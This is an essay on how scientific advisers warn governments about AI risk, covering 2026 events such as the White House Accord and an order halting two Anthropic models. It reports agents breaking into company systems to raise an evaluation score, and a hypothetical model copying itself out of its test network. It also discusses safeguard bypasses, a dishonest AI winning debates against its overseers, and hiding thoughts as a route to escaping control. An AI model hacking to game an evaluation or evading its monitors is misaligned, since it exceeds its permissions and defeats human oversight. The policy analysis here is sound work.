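The evidence that experts influenced policy is stronger here than for Bletchley. The governor commissioned the report, the bill's sponsor said he had drawn on it, and the bill and the report overlap in content. The working group also included a prominent critic of the first bill, which made it harder for opponents to present the second bill as the work of alarmists.

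The working group probably made a law easier to pass and influenced its contents, but California might have passed some transparency law without it. SB 53 already protected whistleblowers before the group's report appeared. Several companies were publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the new duties would add little to their work, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The law does not require third-party assessment, although the group had recommended it.

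### The warnings of 2026

In 2026 an accident helped create an opportunity for government action. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face and Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. No open letter had led the company to do so.

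On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which would make a slowdown possible, but they did not yet ask for one. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatures the next day, and the total later reached 1,386. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and that Anthropic endorsed the statement as a company.

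One signatory, John Schulman of the company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. A company that fears being the only one to slow down has more reason to discuss slowing down once it knows that senior people at its rivals have the same worry. A warning can therefore influence companies even if no politician reads it.

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". He wanted democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk also supported the call, according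 to Gupta (2026), in *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*.

Trump was not persuaded. The next day he said that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). His answer, as summarised by Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, was that whoever wins with AI wins.

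On 29 September, however, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all this. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It creates no legal duty, though it mentions that laws might eventually make sense.

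| What employees or Amodei asked for | What the Accord contains |
|---|---|
| International work on tools for pacing | Nothing |
| Outside evaluators with access like an employee's | An external auditor, with no stated level of access |
| Common safety standards | Regular meetings to agree on standards |
| Limits on the rate of progress | Nothing |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | Nothing |

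The Accord at first had no deadlines. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the administration's AI task force formally adopted its charter in October. The task force agreed dates with the companies on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a first board review. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

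The accidents seem to have influenced the Accord more than the essay did. The companies promised that their models would not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as models at several of them had just done. There were also political reasons to act in September. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that local opposition to data centres was a problem for Republicans before the elections of 3 November. In a September poll, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

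The warnings may still have mattered. Once the heads of rival companies had publicly called for restraint, it would have been awkward for the president to do nothing, and just as awkward for those executives to refuse to sign the Accord. The Accord may also have been a way to relieve the pressure for a slowdown without agreeing to one. The dates fit both explanations, and both could be true.

### What experiments have measured

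Nobody appears to have measured how the statements of 2023 or 2026 affected legislators' decisions. There are, however, experiments on related questions.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed news headlines to 10,800 people in three online experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about present harms, which remained greater. This is good evidence against the complaint that warnings about extinction distract the public from present harms. But the experiments measured only what people reported soon after reading a headline, which may have little to do with how they vote.

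Research on climate change suggests that expert warnings have little effect on policy. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Večkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) told participants that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. People's estimates of scientific agreement became much more accurate. Their own belief and worry rose slightly, but the message did not directly increase their support for public action. Adding that scientists also agree that climate change is a crisis made no further difference. A statement that tells the public only that AI scientists are worried would probably have even less effect, because AI scientists disagree much more than climate scientists do.

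In an experiment with more encouraging results, Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned some US congressional offices to a programme that connected them with researchers on child and family policy (*Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved*). Those offices came to value research more and used more of it in the bills they introduced. Because the programme offered sustained contact rather than public alarm, the result supports briefing legislators before an opportunity to legislate arises. The experiment did not test whether the resulting laws were better.

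### Whether alarm moves states towards a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that expert alarm is making a moratorium on superintelligence more likely. They model two countries that each choose between racing and pausing. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Loss of control costs both countries *C*. Pausing carries no risk of losing control, while a country that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of it. If the rival pauses, a country does best to pause as well when

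*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15) × (1 − *e*^(−*B*)) × (1 − *p*) − 1

Here *p* is the country's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and *B* is the boost it gets from racing. Suppose the countries are evenly matched (*p* = 0.5), the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), and *B* is 1.5, as in one of the paper's cases. Then losing control must be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good (*C* ≥ 1.6). If the rival is racing, a similar formula gives a threshold of 8.9. Between these two values, each country prefers to pause only if it trusts the other to do so.

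The model shows that a moratorium can serve a country's own interests. The paper's claim that expert warnings are raising governments' estimate of *C* is weaker. Roussel and colleagues write that the warnings of 2023 "triggered rapid political action", citing the executive order, the Bletchley summit and the safety institutes that followed. They do not consider what else might have caused these events, or mention that Trump later revoked the order. Two of the seven authors have positions at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, though that does not affect the mathematics.

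Their opinion polls do not establish a trend either. They report that about 60 per cent of Americans supported a six-month pause in 2023. In the September 2026 poll, after far more alarming events, 55 per cent said it would be good to slow AI development. The questions differ, so the lower figure does not prove that support fell, but it is hardly evidence that support rose. The polls also do not measure *C*, how bad a government thinks losing control would be compared with the benefit of winning.

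A warning can also increase *W*. An expert who says superintelligence could escape human control usually also says it would be immensely powerful, and a government may conclude that it must build it first. In the same example, reducing *W* from 1 to 0.7 lowers the first threshold from 1.6 to 0.8. A warning that raised a government's estimate of *W* from 0.7 to 1 would have to raise its estimate of *C* substantially just to leave it equally willing to pause. Trump's response to Amodei suggests that people who give such warnings do run this risk.

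### How warnings fail

Some warnings fail because they include a date. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform radiologists within five years. Five years later hospitals were still short of radiologists, and critics have quoted the remark against him ever since. The remark has no bearing on whether AI could escape control, but voters have little besides an expert's past forecasts to help them judge new ones.

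Amodei's essay contains a forecast of this kind. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a swarm of agents as badly misaligned as OpenAI's could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He is describing what a swarm could do, not what it will do, but many people will forget the difference. If the internet still works in October 2027, some will say he was wrong, and he will have no easy way to show he was right. A safer warning would give a probability and name a test, such as whether agents can take over a large simulated network, so that people could check the claim without waiting for a disaster.

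Experts can also weaken each other's influence by disagreeing. Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from AGI because no past data exist to calibrate the estimate. A legislator who hears this from one witness and an estimate of 20 per cent from another may follow the one whose conclusion is more convenient. Experts who disagree about the danger could still tell legislators which measures they all support. California's working group did roughly this, although the result was a milder law.

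Party division is harder for scientists to overcome. According to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War*, Barack Obama and Kamala Harris called for public oversight of AI in September 2026, while Trump opposed a slowdown. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, found Congress divided and inactive, and thought major legislation unlikely before a serious incident. Once people associate a warning with one party, the other has a reason to reject it whatever the evidence, and to repeal any measure based on it when it next wins power. Who gives the warning also matters. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes Amodei as a bogeyman to Trump's supporters, so the same proposal might have been better received from a scientist without that reputation.

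Finally, a window for action can close after governments adopt only a weak measure. In June 2026, the same month the US government suspended two models, Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give the government access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The Accord may have a similar effect. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled. If most politicians agree with Sacks, they may not consider a stronger measure until the next accident.

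A weak measure can also lead to a stronger one. If an auditor finds that a company's controls don't work, legislators will have evidence they didn't have before. A stronger measure is more likely to follow if the first one requires someone to publish the findings and sets a date for reviewing them, so advisers should be reluctant to give up those provisions in negotiations.

### Speaking early or holding back

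The best argument for warning early is that governments need time to act. In the earlier example of a possible loss of control by December 2027, a government that needed a new licensing law would have had to begin in December 2025, seven months before the employees' statement. Amodei made a similar point in June 2026, when he welcomed policymakers' growing openness but feared that their actions were at least a year behind AI's progress. Early warnings also give specialists time to work out a proposal and find its faults. If scientists stay silent until they are sure, companies and campaigners will probably write the proposals instead.

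Those who favour holding back warnings point out that people stop listening to an expert who raises the alarm too many times. A warning issued before anyone knows how to address the danger may use up attention and produce a bad law. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, signed the July statement but cautioned that "a bad implementation can make things worse". An early warning may also encourage a race, and a government that has rejected a proposal may be embarrassed to adopt it later.

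These concerns apply mainly to public warnings. Scientists can brief officials, draft legal texts and publish tests years before a political opportunity arises, with little risk to their credibility if the danger turns out to be smaller than they feared. They should usually wait to issue a public warning until they can propose a specific measure that a government could adopt within a few months. But if the lead time is about to run out, they should speak even if the proposal is unfinished and the political moment is poor, because waiting is riskier than speaking too soon.

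## Choosing between analysis and advocacy as a scientific adviser

A scientist who decides to speak also has to decide whether to recommend anything. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., who has long studied climate policy, describes four main roles for scientists in *The Honest Broker* (2007). A pure scientist publishes findings and takes no part in policy. A science arbiter answers a decision-maker's factual questions. An issue advocate argues for a particular policy. An honest broker sets out the range of policy options and their consequences without choosing among them.

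Suppose evaluators find that a new AI model copied itself to a computer outside the test network in 6 of 50 trials. The table shows how a scientist in each role might report this result to a minister.

| Role | What the scientist might tell the minister |
|---|---|
| Pure scientist | "The model copied itself to an outside computer in 6 of 50 trials. Our paper describes the method." |
| Science arbiter | "You asked whether this could happen outside a laboratory. On a poorly defended network, we think it could. We have not tested a well-defended one." |
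| Issue advocate | "The model copied itself in 6 of 50 trials. I think that is too dangerous, and you should ban its release." |
| Honest broker | "You could allow the release, limit it to approved customers or ban it. A limit would expose fewer networks but would not protect against a careless customer. A ban would protect more people, but they would lose the model's benefits, and a rival might release something similar within months." |

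A fifth scientist might say, "The science shows that you must ban this model." No experiment can show that, because the case for a ban also depends on how much risk is acceptable. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke calls this person a "stealth issue advocate", someone who hides a policy preference behind the role of pure scientist or arbiter. He considers open advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy, but thinks stealth advocacy is the fastest way to politicise science.

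### When each role fits

Pielke advises scientists to choose a role based on whether people agree about the goal and how certain the facts are. He imagines fifty people in an auditorium who hear that a tornado is coming. They all want to survive, so they mainly need to know where the tornado is and how fast it is moving, and a scientist can tell them. Then he imagines the same people deciding whether to allow abortion in their community. More information would not settle the question, because they disagree about values. In *Tornado politics and abortion politics*, Pannell (2007) gives climate change as an obvious example of an issue that is like the abortion case but that scientists often treat like the tornado.

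According to 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, Pielke leaves scientists a choice between advocacy and brokering when the facts are uncertain and people disagree about values. Whether to halt AI training for six months is such a decision. Some smaller decisions about AI are more like Pielke's tornado example. If a model were spreading through a hospital's computers, nearly everyone would want to stop it, and engineers could explain how without debating acceptable risk.

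Pielke thinks one person can rarely be a good arbiter or broker on a heated issue, because nobody knows everything relevant and everyone has biases. He would give both jobs to committees with good connections to policymakers. He accepts that brokers are sometimes unnecessary, since advocacy groups may together cover all the options. A committee is most useful when a debate is stuck on two options, because its members can look for another that nobody is promoting.

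### Objections to the honest broker

The most common objection is that brokers also influence the decision, because they choose which options to present. Pielke compares them to a travel website, which shows people where they could go without recommending a destination, but someone still has to decide which hotels the website lists and in what order. If an adviser offers a minister three kinds of voluntary audit and one halt, the halt looks extreme, whereas a six-month halt looks moderate when the other options are halts of three and twelve months. Brokers can reduce this influence by explaining how they chose the options and by letting people on each side add one.

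Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and society, argued in a critical review of Pielke's book (American Scientist, 2008) that the boundary between his two kinds of politics moves as knowledge grows. Climate evidence, for instance, has turned habits people once regarded as private choices into matters of public concern. She also thought experts sometimes serve the public better by narrowing the options. Her example was the Warnock report of 1984, which helped Britain settle a bitter dispute over embryo research by proposing a limit of 14 days after fertilisation.

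A philosopher chaired the committee in this example, and the government had asked it to recommend a policy. The example therefore supports asking a broad committee to find a compromise more than it supports letting individual scientists narrow the options on their own authority. Jasanoff herself wanted experts to be honest brokers of scientific alternatives and to disclose how much they do not know.

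A more serious objection is that silence can favour the present course. Companies will keep training larger models unless someone stops them, and an adviser who recommends nothing makes that a little easier. The Breakthrough Institute's *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?* asks whether climate scientists who fear that inaction endangers society are morally obliged to promote a policy. A scientist who knows of a serious danger from AI surely has a duty to reveal it. It is less clear that they have a duty to propose a remedy, since diplomats or lawyers may know more about what would work.

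An adviser who is not allowed to make recommendations can still describe the present course as one of the options, state what will probably happen if nobody acts, and say how long the government has to decide. This removes much of the bias toward the present course that the adviser's silence would create.

### Yoshua Bengio's several roles

Yoshua Bengio is not allowed to recommend policy as chair of the International AI Safety Report or co-chair of the UN panel, but he does state his own views as an individual. He mostly kept these roles apart in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview for the launch of the report's second edition. As chair, he said researchers now had evidence, such as early signs of deception, for concerns that had been only theoretical a year earlier. Speaking as an AI researcher rather than as chair, he said it was in countries' rational interest to reach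 an international agreement, as they had done on nuclear weapons.

From this label, a minister can tell that the report's hundred or so contributors have not endorsed such an agreement. But Bengio separated the two roles less clearly elsewhere in the interview. He observed that AI was advancing much faster than the methods for managing its risks, and that this "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". The comparison of speeds is an assessment of evidence, but the conclusion that policymakers should now act is a mild recommendation, which he seems to have made as chair.

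People will also remember what they know about a speaker, even when he labels his statements. Bengio signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and supported California's first AI safety bill, so a sceptic may suspect that his policy views affected which evidence the report included. He could address this by presenting the findings with a contributor who opposes an international agreement. If both described the evidence the same way, listeners would have good reason to think that his politics had not determined the description.

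Governments could require the chair of a scientific panel to say nothing about policy. The panel would look more neutral, but the chair would still have the same opinions, and readers could no longer take them into account. The rule would also remove some of the best-informed people from public debate. It seems better to let chairs express policy views that they openly label as personal, provided that they do not use the launch of a report to promote them.

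### Geoffrey Irving's call for a pause

Geoffrey Irving worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined the UK AI Security Institute in April 2024, where he became chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he said he aimed to inform governments about AI risks and help society coordinate its decisions. He was already worried while in office, and in *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast published on 1 March 2026, he explained why the theory of machine learning remained fragile and why current safety techniques might never be very reliable.

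By the summer he had left to help found Resolution, a non-profit that studies how to align superintelligence with human aims. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had moved for family reasons, so he did not resign in protest. In the same interview, which Reed (2026) dates to 29 June, the interviewer asked him when AI development should slow down. He answered "Now" and added that a careful analysis would probably have put the right time in the past.

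Irving's argument starts from companies' plan to control stronger models by training them to behave well, using models to help supervise other models, and monitoring the results. He thinks this could work, but all the evidence for it comes from models that are still weaker than people in important ways, and he expects a sudden change once models surpass the people who check them.

Irving gave an example from DeepMind in about 2022. Researchers had trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When they then trained it to write poetry, it would write racist poems. The good behaviour had not carried over to a new kind of task, and Irving fears the same failure on a much larger scale. Tom Reed, the interviewer, suggested that more capable models would generalise better. Irving agreed that they might, but did not think people should rely on that.

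Another of Irving's examples is debate, a method in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge to help the judge find out which is right. His colleague Beth Barnes tested the idea at OpenAI with human debaters, who argued about physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that the honest one could not find the flaw. Irving says that researchers still have no good solution, and that other methods in which models help supervise models could fail for the same reason.

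In a TIME essay of 3 October 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent. He wrote that the outcome depends on what people do in the next two to ten years, and that the time to pause is now. According to Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns of 50% Chance Superintelligent AI Kills Humanity* (2026), he thinks an AI system would need only four skills to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordination with other agents. Companies already train models for abilities very close to these.

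Irving says he is "not claiming precision". He uses the figure to say that experts have not settled some of the most basic debates about AI, and he does not expect them to do so before it is too late to change course.

A minister has to ask how the unsettled debates combine, because they do not automatically produce even odds of extinction. If extinction required four independent things to go wrong, each with an even chance, its probability would be about 6 per cent, but if any one of the four were enough, it would be about 94 per cent. Irving seems to think AI systems are nearly certain to acquire the necessary skills, so most of the doubt concerns what they will want and how people will respond.

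The case for acting before experts agree is persuasive. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, and the researcher Ege Erdil. Erdil put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent. They agreed that society needed a serious plan in either case, so the government could start work on one without first finding out which of them was right.

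Irving's recommendation also depends on how much a pause would help, since even a 50 per cent risk does not justify a disruptive halt that barely reduces it. He expects at least some effect because the safest training methods may be two to ten times slower than the alternatives, and companies in a race cannot easily accept the delay. He acknowledges that a pause would delay the benefits of stronger models, though he expects existing models to support economic growth for years. He also thinks a pause would slow progress without stopping it. He has no settled view on whether to restrict research, chips or something else, so a minister he convinced would still need other people to design the measure.

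Five days before the essay appeared, Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, called on countries to strengthen and build defences (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). Irving supports this. He told 80,000 Hours that any government could improve its own defences against biological and cyber attacks, and that governments should also try for temporary pauses and a broader treaty. The open question is how much governments should do beyond building defences.

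Leaving government gave Irving the freedom to recommend a pause in public but also reduced his access. He recalled that governments sometimes listen only to other governments, and that they took outside groups' research more seriously when the institute presented it alongside its own. David Krueger, who helped set up the institute and left in early 2024, made a similar choice. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* reports that he now runs Evitable, which campaigns for enforceable international limits on AI capabilities. If only former advisers can call for a halt, the public cannot tell how many current advisers agree with them. A government could help by publishing its advisers' estimates of what a halt would achieve, including their disagreements, and leaving the recommendation to ministers.

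### Scientists who work for AI companies

Dario Amodei trained as a physicist and now runs Anthropic, whose products his proposals would regulate. The media scholar Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei should not be the one to set the pace. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere and that all three parts of his September plan could be good ideas. But he points out that Anthropic is ahead in the race and about to sell shares to the public. He thinks every proposal in the plan benefits Anthropic, and that the company can revise any that gets in its way.

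Karpf's best example is the proposal to place outside evaluators inside each company. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and enforces this with heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the salary will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and may not want to annoy a future employer. Karpf thinks the arrangement would resemble Arthur Andersen's auditing of the energy company Enron more than modern bank supervision.

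The main reply is that insiders know the most. They see models months before anyone else, as well as failed experiments that companies never publish. Outsiders quickly lose this knowledge. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he could not be certain how companies had trained recent models because he had not worked at one in that period. People who wrote rules without help from company scientists could easily regulate a method that the companies had stopped using.

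Insiders' opinions are less reliable than their information. Irving suggested that company researchers might be more optimistic than he is because of an "evaporative cooling effect", in which those who doubt that good behaviour will carry over to stronger models tend to leave and the more confident stay. The science writer Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, suspects a bias in the other direction and calls the danger of extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. If both are partly right, officials cannot correct for a company's influence just by raising or lowering its employees' estimates of the danger.

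Karpf makes a strong argument about who should make the rules, but gives little reason to ignore what company scientists report. Legislators can treat these scientists as witnesses, require them to hand over test results, and give most weight to claims that others can check or that harm the company's interests. A law could also address much of Karpf's worry about evaluators by paying them from a levy on all developers and barring them from working for a developer for two years afterwards.

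### Whether advocacy costs scientists trust

Many scientists avoid recommending policies because they fear losing the public's trust. Boykoff and Oonk (2020) surveyed and interviewed American climate researchers, and describe academics who are reluctant to apply their work to policy and do not want to be called advocates. Experiments suggest that this fear is exaggerated for most policy advice but justified when scientists engage in party politics.

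Kotcher and colleagues (2017), in *Does engagement in advocacy hurt the credibility of scientists?*, randomly assigned 1,235 Americans to read one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a plain report of a finding to support for a specific policy. People found the scientist about equally credible in five of the six cases, including when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. His credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ significantly between the six statements.

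The drop for nuclear power suggests that people react to the particular policy as well as to the act of advocacy. Participants may not have expected a climate scientist to favour nuclear power, or may have disliked it. The experiment measured only immediate reactions to one statement by a stranger, so it does not show what happens to a well-known scientist who campaigns for years.

Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, studied a case in which advocacy did harm. The journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. The following summer, Zhang showed a random selection of more than 4,000 Americans information about the endorsement. Among Trump supporters, seeing this information greatly reduced trust in *Nature* and cut requests for the journal's articles on vaccines by more than a third. Their trust in scientists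 in general also fell. Biden supporters hardly changed their opinion of the journal, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's view of the candidates. The endorsement seems to have reduced trust in *Nature* without achieving much, although the journal's editors said they would still endorse candidates when necessary.

More recent work supports this. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, showed invented profiles of academics with different political posts on Twitter to about 3,700 Americans. Respondents found politically neutral academics the most credible, and credibility fell as the posts became more strongly left-wing or right-wing. But in a 2025 survey of almost 72,000 people in 68 countries, 52 per cent agreed that scientists should be more involved in policymaking.

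None of these experiments tested a scientist who recommends halting AI development. Doing so is probably closer to recommending carbon limits, as in Kotcher's experiment, than to endorsing a candidate, at least while some members of both parties support a halt. The risk to the scientist's credibility would grow if a halt became one party's policy.

### Working rules for advisers

An adviser who wants to recommend a halt openly might write: "I am speaking for myself, not for my institute. An AI company pays for two of my students. I think there is about a 10 per cent chance of a serious loss-of-control accident by 2030. I would support a six-month halt even if the chance were 2 per cent, but that is my judgement of acceptable risk, and yours may differ. If three independent teams spent a year trying to make these models escape and failed, I would withdraw the recommendation."

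The adviser's first sentence states the capacity in which they speak, and should include the limits of their expertise. For example, in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that he had agreed to join the scientific advisory panel of a new AI safety institute "not because I am an expert" but because he did not know how worried to be. People can notice that an adviser has not made this capacity clear when an official title appears under a personal opinion, or when an employer has to explain that its scientist was not speaking for it. Pielke is also wary of experts who call themselves "science communicators" without thinking about which role they have taken, because they can easily become stealth advocates.

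Advisers should also separate their estimates from their recommendations. Someone who mixes the two will tend to judge evidence by the policy it supports. *When Scientists Politicize Science* (Pielke, 2006) describes a dispute over a climate paper in which the scientists who publicly accepted the paper all opposed the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit emissions, and those who rejected it all supported the treaty. One such case proves little about any individual, but an adviser who never accepts a result that weakens the case for their preferred policy is probably not judging results on their merits. A minister can test for this by asking whether the recommendation would change if the estimate were half as large.

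Advisers should disclose their jobs, shares, research funding and links to campaigns. Irving's essay, for instance, identifies him as chief scientist of Resolution, whose research would probably become more valuable during a pause. A breach is usually discovered when someone else reveals an interest first, as Casper and colleagues did when they criticised a 2024 article and disclosed the interests of several of its authors.

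An adviser's associates can also suggest a hidden interest. In a 2006 column, Pielke described how a free-market group promoted scientists who saw little effect of global warming on hurricanes, while an environmental group promoted those who saw a large one. Both views were scientifically respectable, but the public could reasonably take them for political ones. The hurricane expert Kerry Emanuel then organised nine colleagues from both sides to write a joint statement. They agreed that the main danger was the growing number of people and buildings on vulnerable coasts, whatever the effect of warming on hurricanes. Pielke advises scientists to ask for people with other views to appear beside them. An AI adviser who refuses to appear with any critic gives the public a reason to be suspicious.

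Finally, advisers should state what would change their minds, in terms others can check. Irving comes close by naming the unsolved problem with debate, since a method that reliably exposed hidden flaws would weaken his case for a pause. A journalist or an official can compare an adviser's dated statements to see whether the condition has changed.

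## Ordering a halt and deciding when to lift it

Whoever orders a halt must write down who may issue the order, what evidence justifies it, whose knowledge counts, who can review it and what ends the halt. Advisers who recommend a halt can leave these details to others.

Much of this list comes from *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), which compares the laws for stopping escalators, chemical plants, trains, aircraft and AI systems. Perez asks what people can physically stop, who has the authority to stop it, what evidence is enough and whose knowledge counts. He treats review as part of the question of authority. He adds that an emergency order against an AI system should give reasons, expire after a short period unless renewed, and name the conditions for resuming and the person who may certify that they have been met.

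It is less obvious what people can physically stop with AI than with an escalator. An AI agent is a model connected to a program that can act, for instance by sending messages or making payments. The program may still carry out instructions it has already received after the developer stops the model, and shutting down the program's server still leaves the model available to other people. Perez counts six places where someone could interrupt an agent, from the model to the power supply, and different companies often control them. An order to one company may therefore leave part of the activity running.

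Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI. They are the EU's AI Act, a Californian law on labelling AI content, two Chinese measures, two South Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law. The Californian requirement applies when a customer removes a model's ability to label its output. None of the seven fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what records to keep or when operation may resume. These gaps matter more than the low proportion of documents with binding requirements, because thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which would not be expected to contain a general power to halt AI.

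The legal power to order a halt is also useless if nobody can carry out the order. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI, and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of them. Where a stop was feasible but missing, cases of fraud or fake images mostly lacked someone with clear authority to stop the system, while cases involving vehicles and robots mostly lacked the technical means. These figures are approximate, because the two models agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system in only about 80 per cent of incidents before Perez resolved their differences. Still, a government that wants to be able to halt AI agents would have to require companies to build the means beforehand.

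### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), "until further notice" Anthropic would need a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The rule covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone that evening.

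American users therefore lost access too, although Lutnick's order had not restricted them. The order halted the use of two models but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones, so it was not a pause in AI development.

The order took the form of an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had often sent such letters about semiconductor sales to China, but never one this broad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers Lutnick cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence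 services in certain countries, including China and Russia, will obtain an item. This second power seems too narrow to justify cutting off ordinary Canadian users.

It was also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. A user sends a question and receives an answer, but the model's weights stay on the company's servers. Mayer Brown points to three opinions from 2009 to 2014 in which the department said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

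The department's best reply is probably that access to a model gives away some of its technology, because a rival can train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this and still calls the department's likely reading "a considerable stretch". Under the same rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out its source code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic and found the legal framework plausible on its face. Some of a model's answers might also count as controlled information if they helped someone build a cyberweapon, but that is a better argument for controlling dangerous answers than for banning all foreign use.

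### The evidence for the order

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The government and the company disagreed about how much this mattered.

The government feared that intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A senior official told Fox Business that the bypass had given access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, and that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the company had refused a request to fix the fault or withdraw the model. The government published no technical finding to support this account.

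Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the bypass as narrow. The company had received only verbal evidence, and the demonstration it reviewed had revealed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, nobody could release a new frontier model. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". A person close to the company denied that it had refused to fix anything, and said officials, without giving details, had first asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

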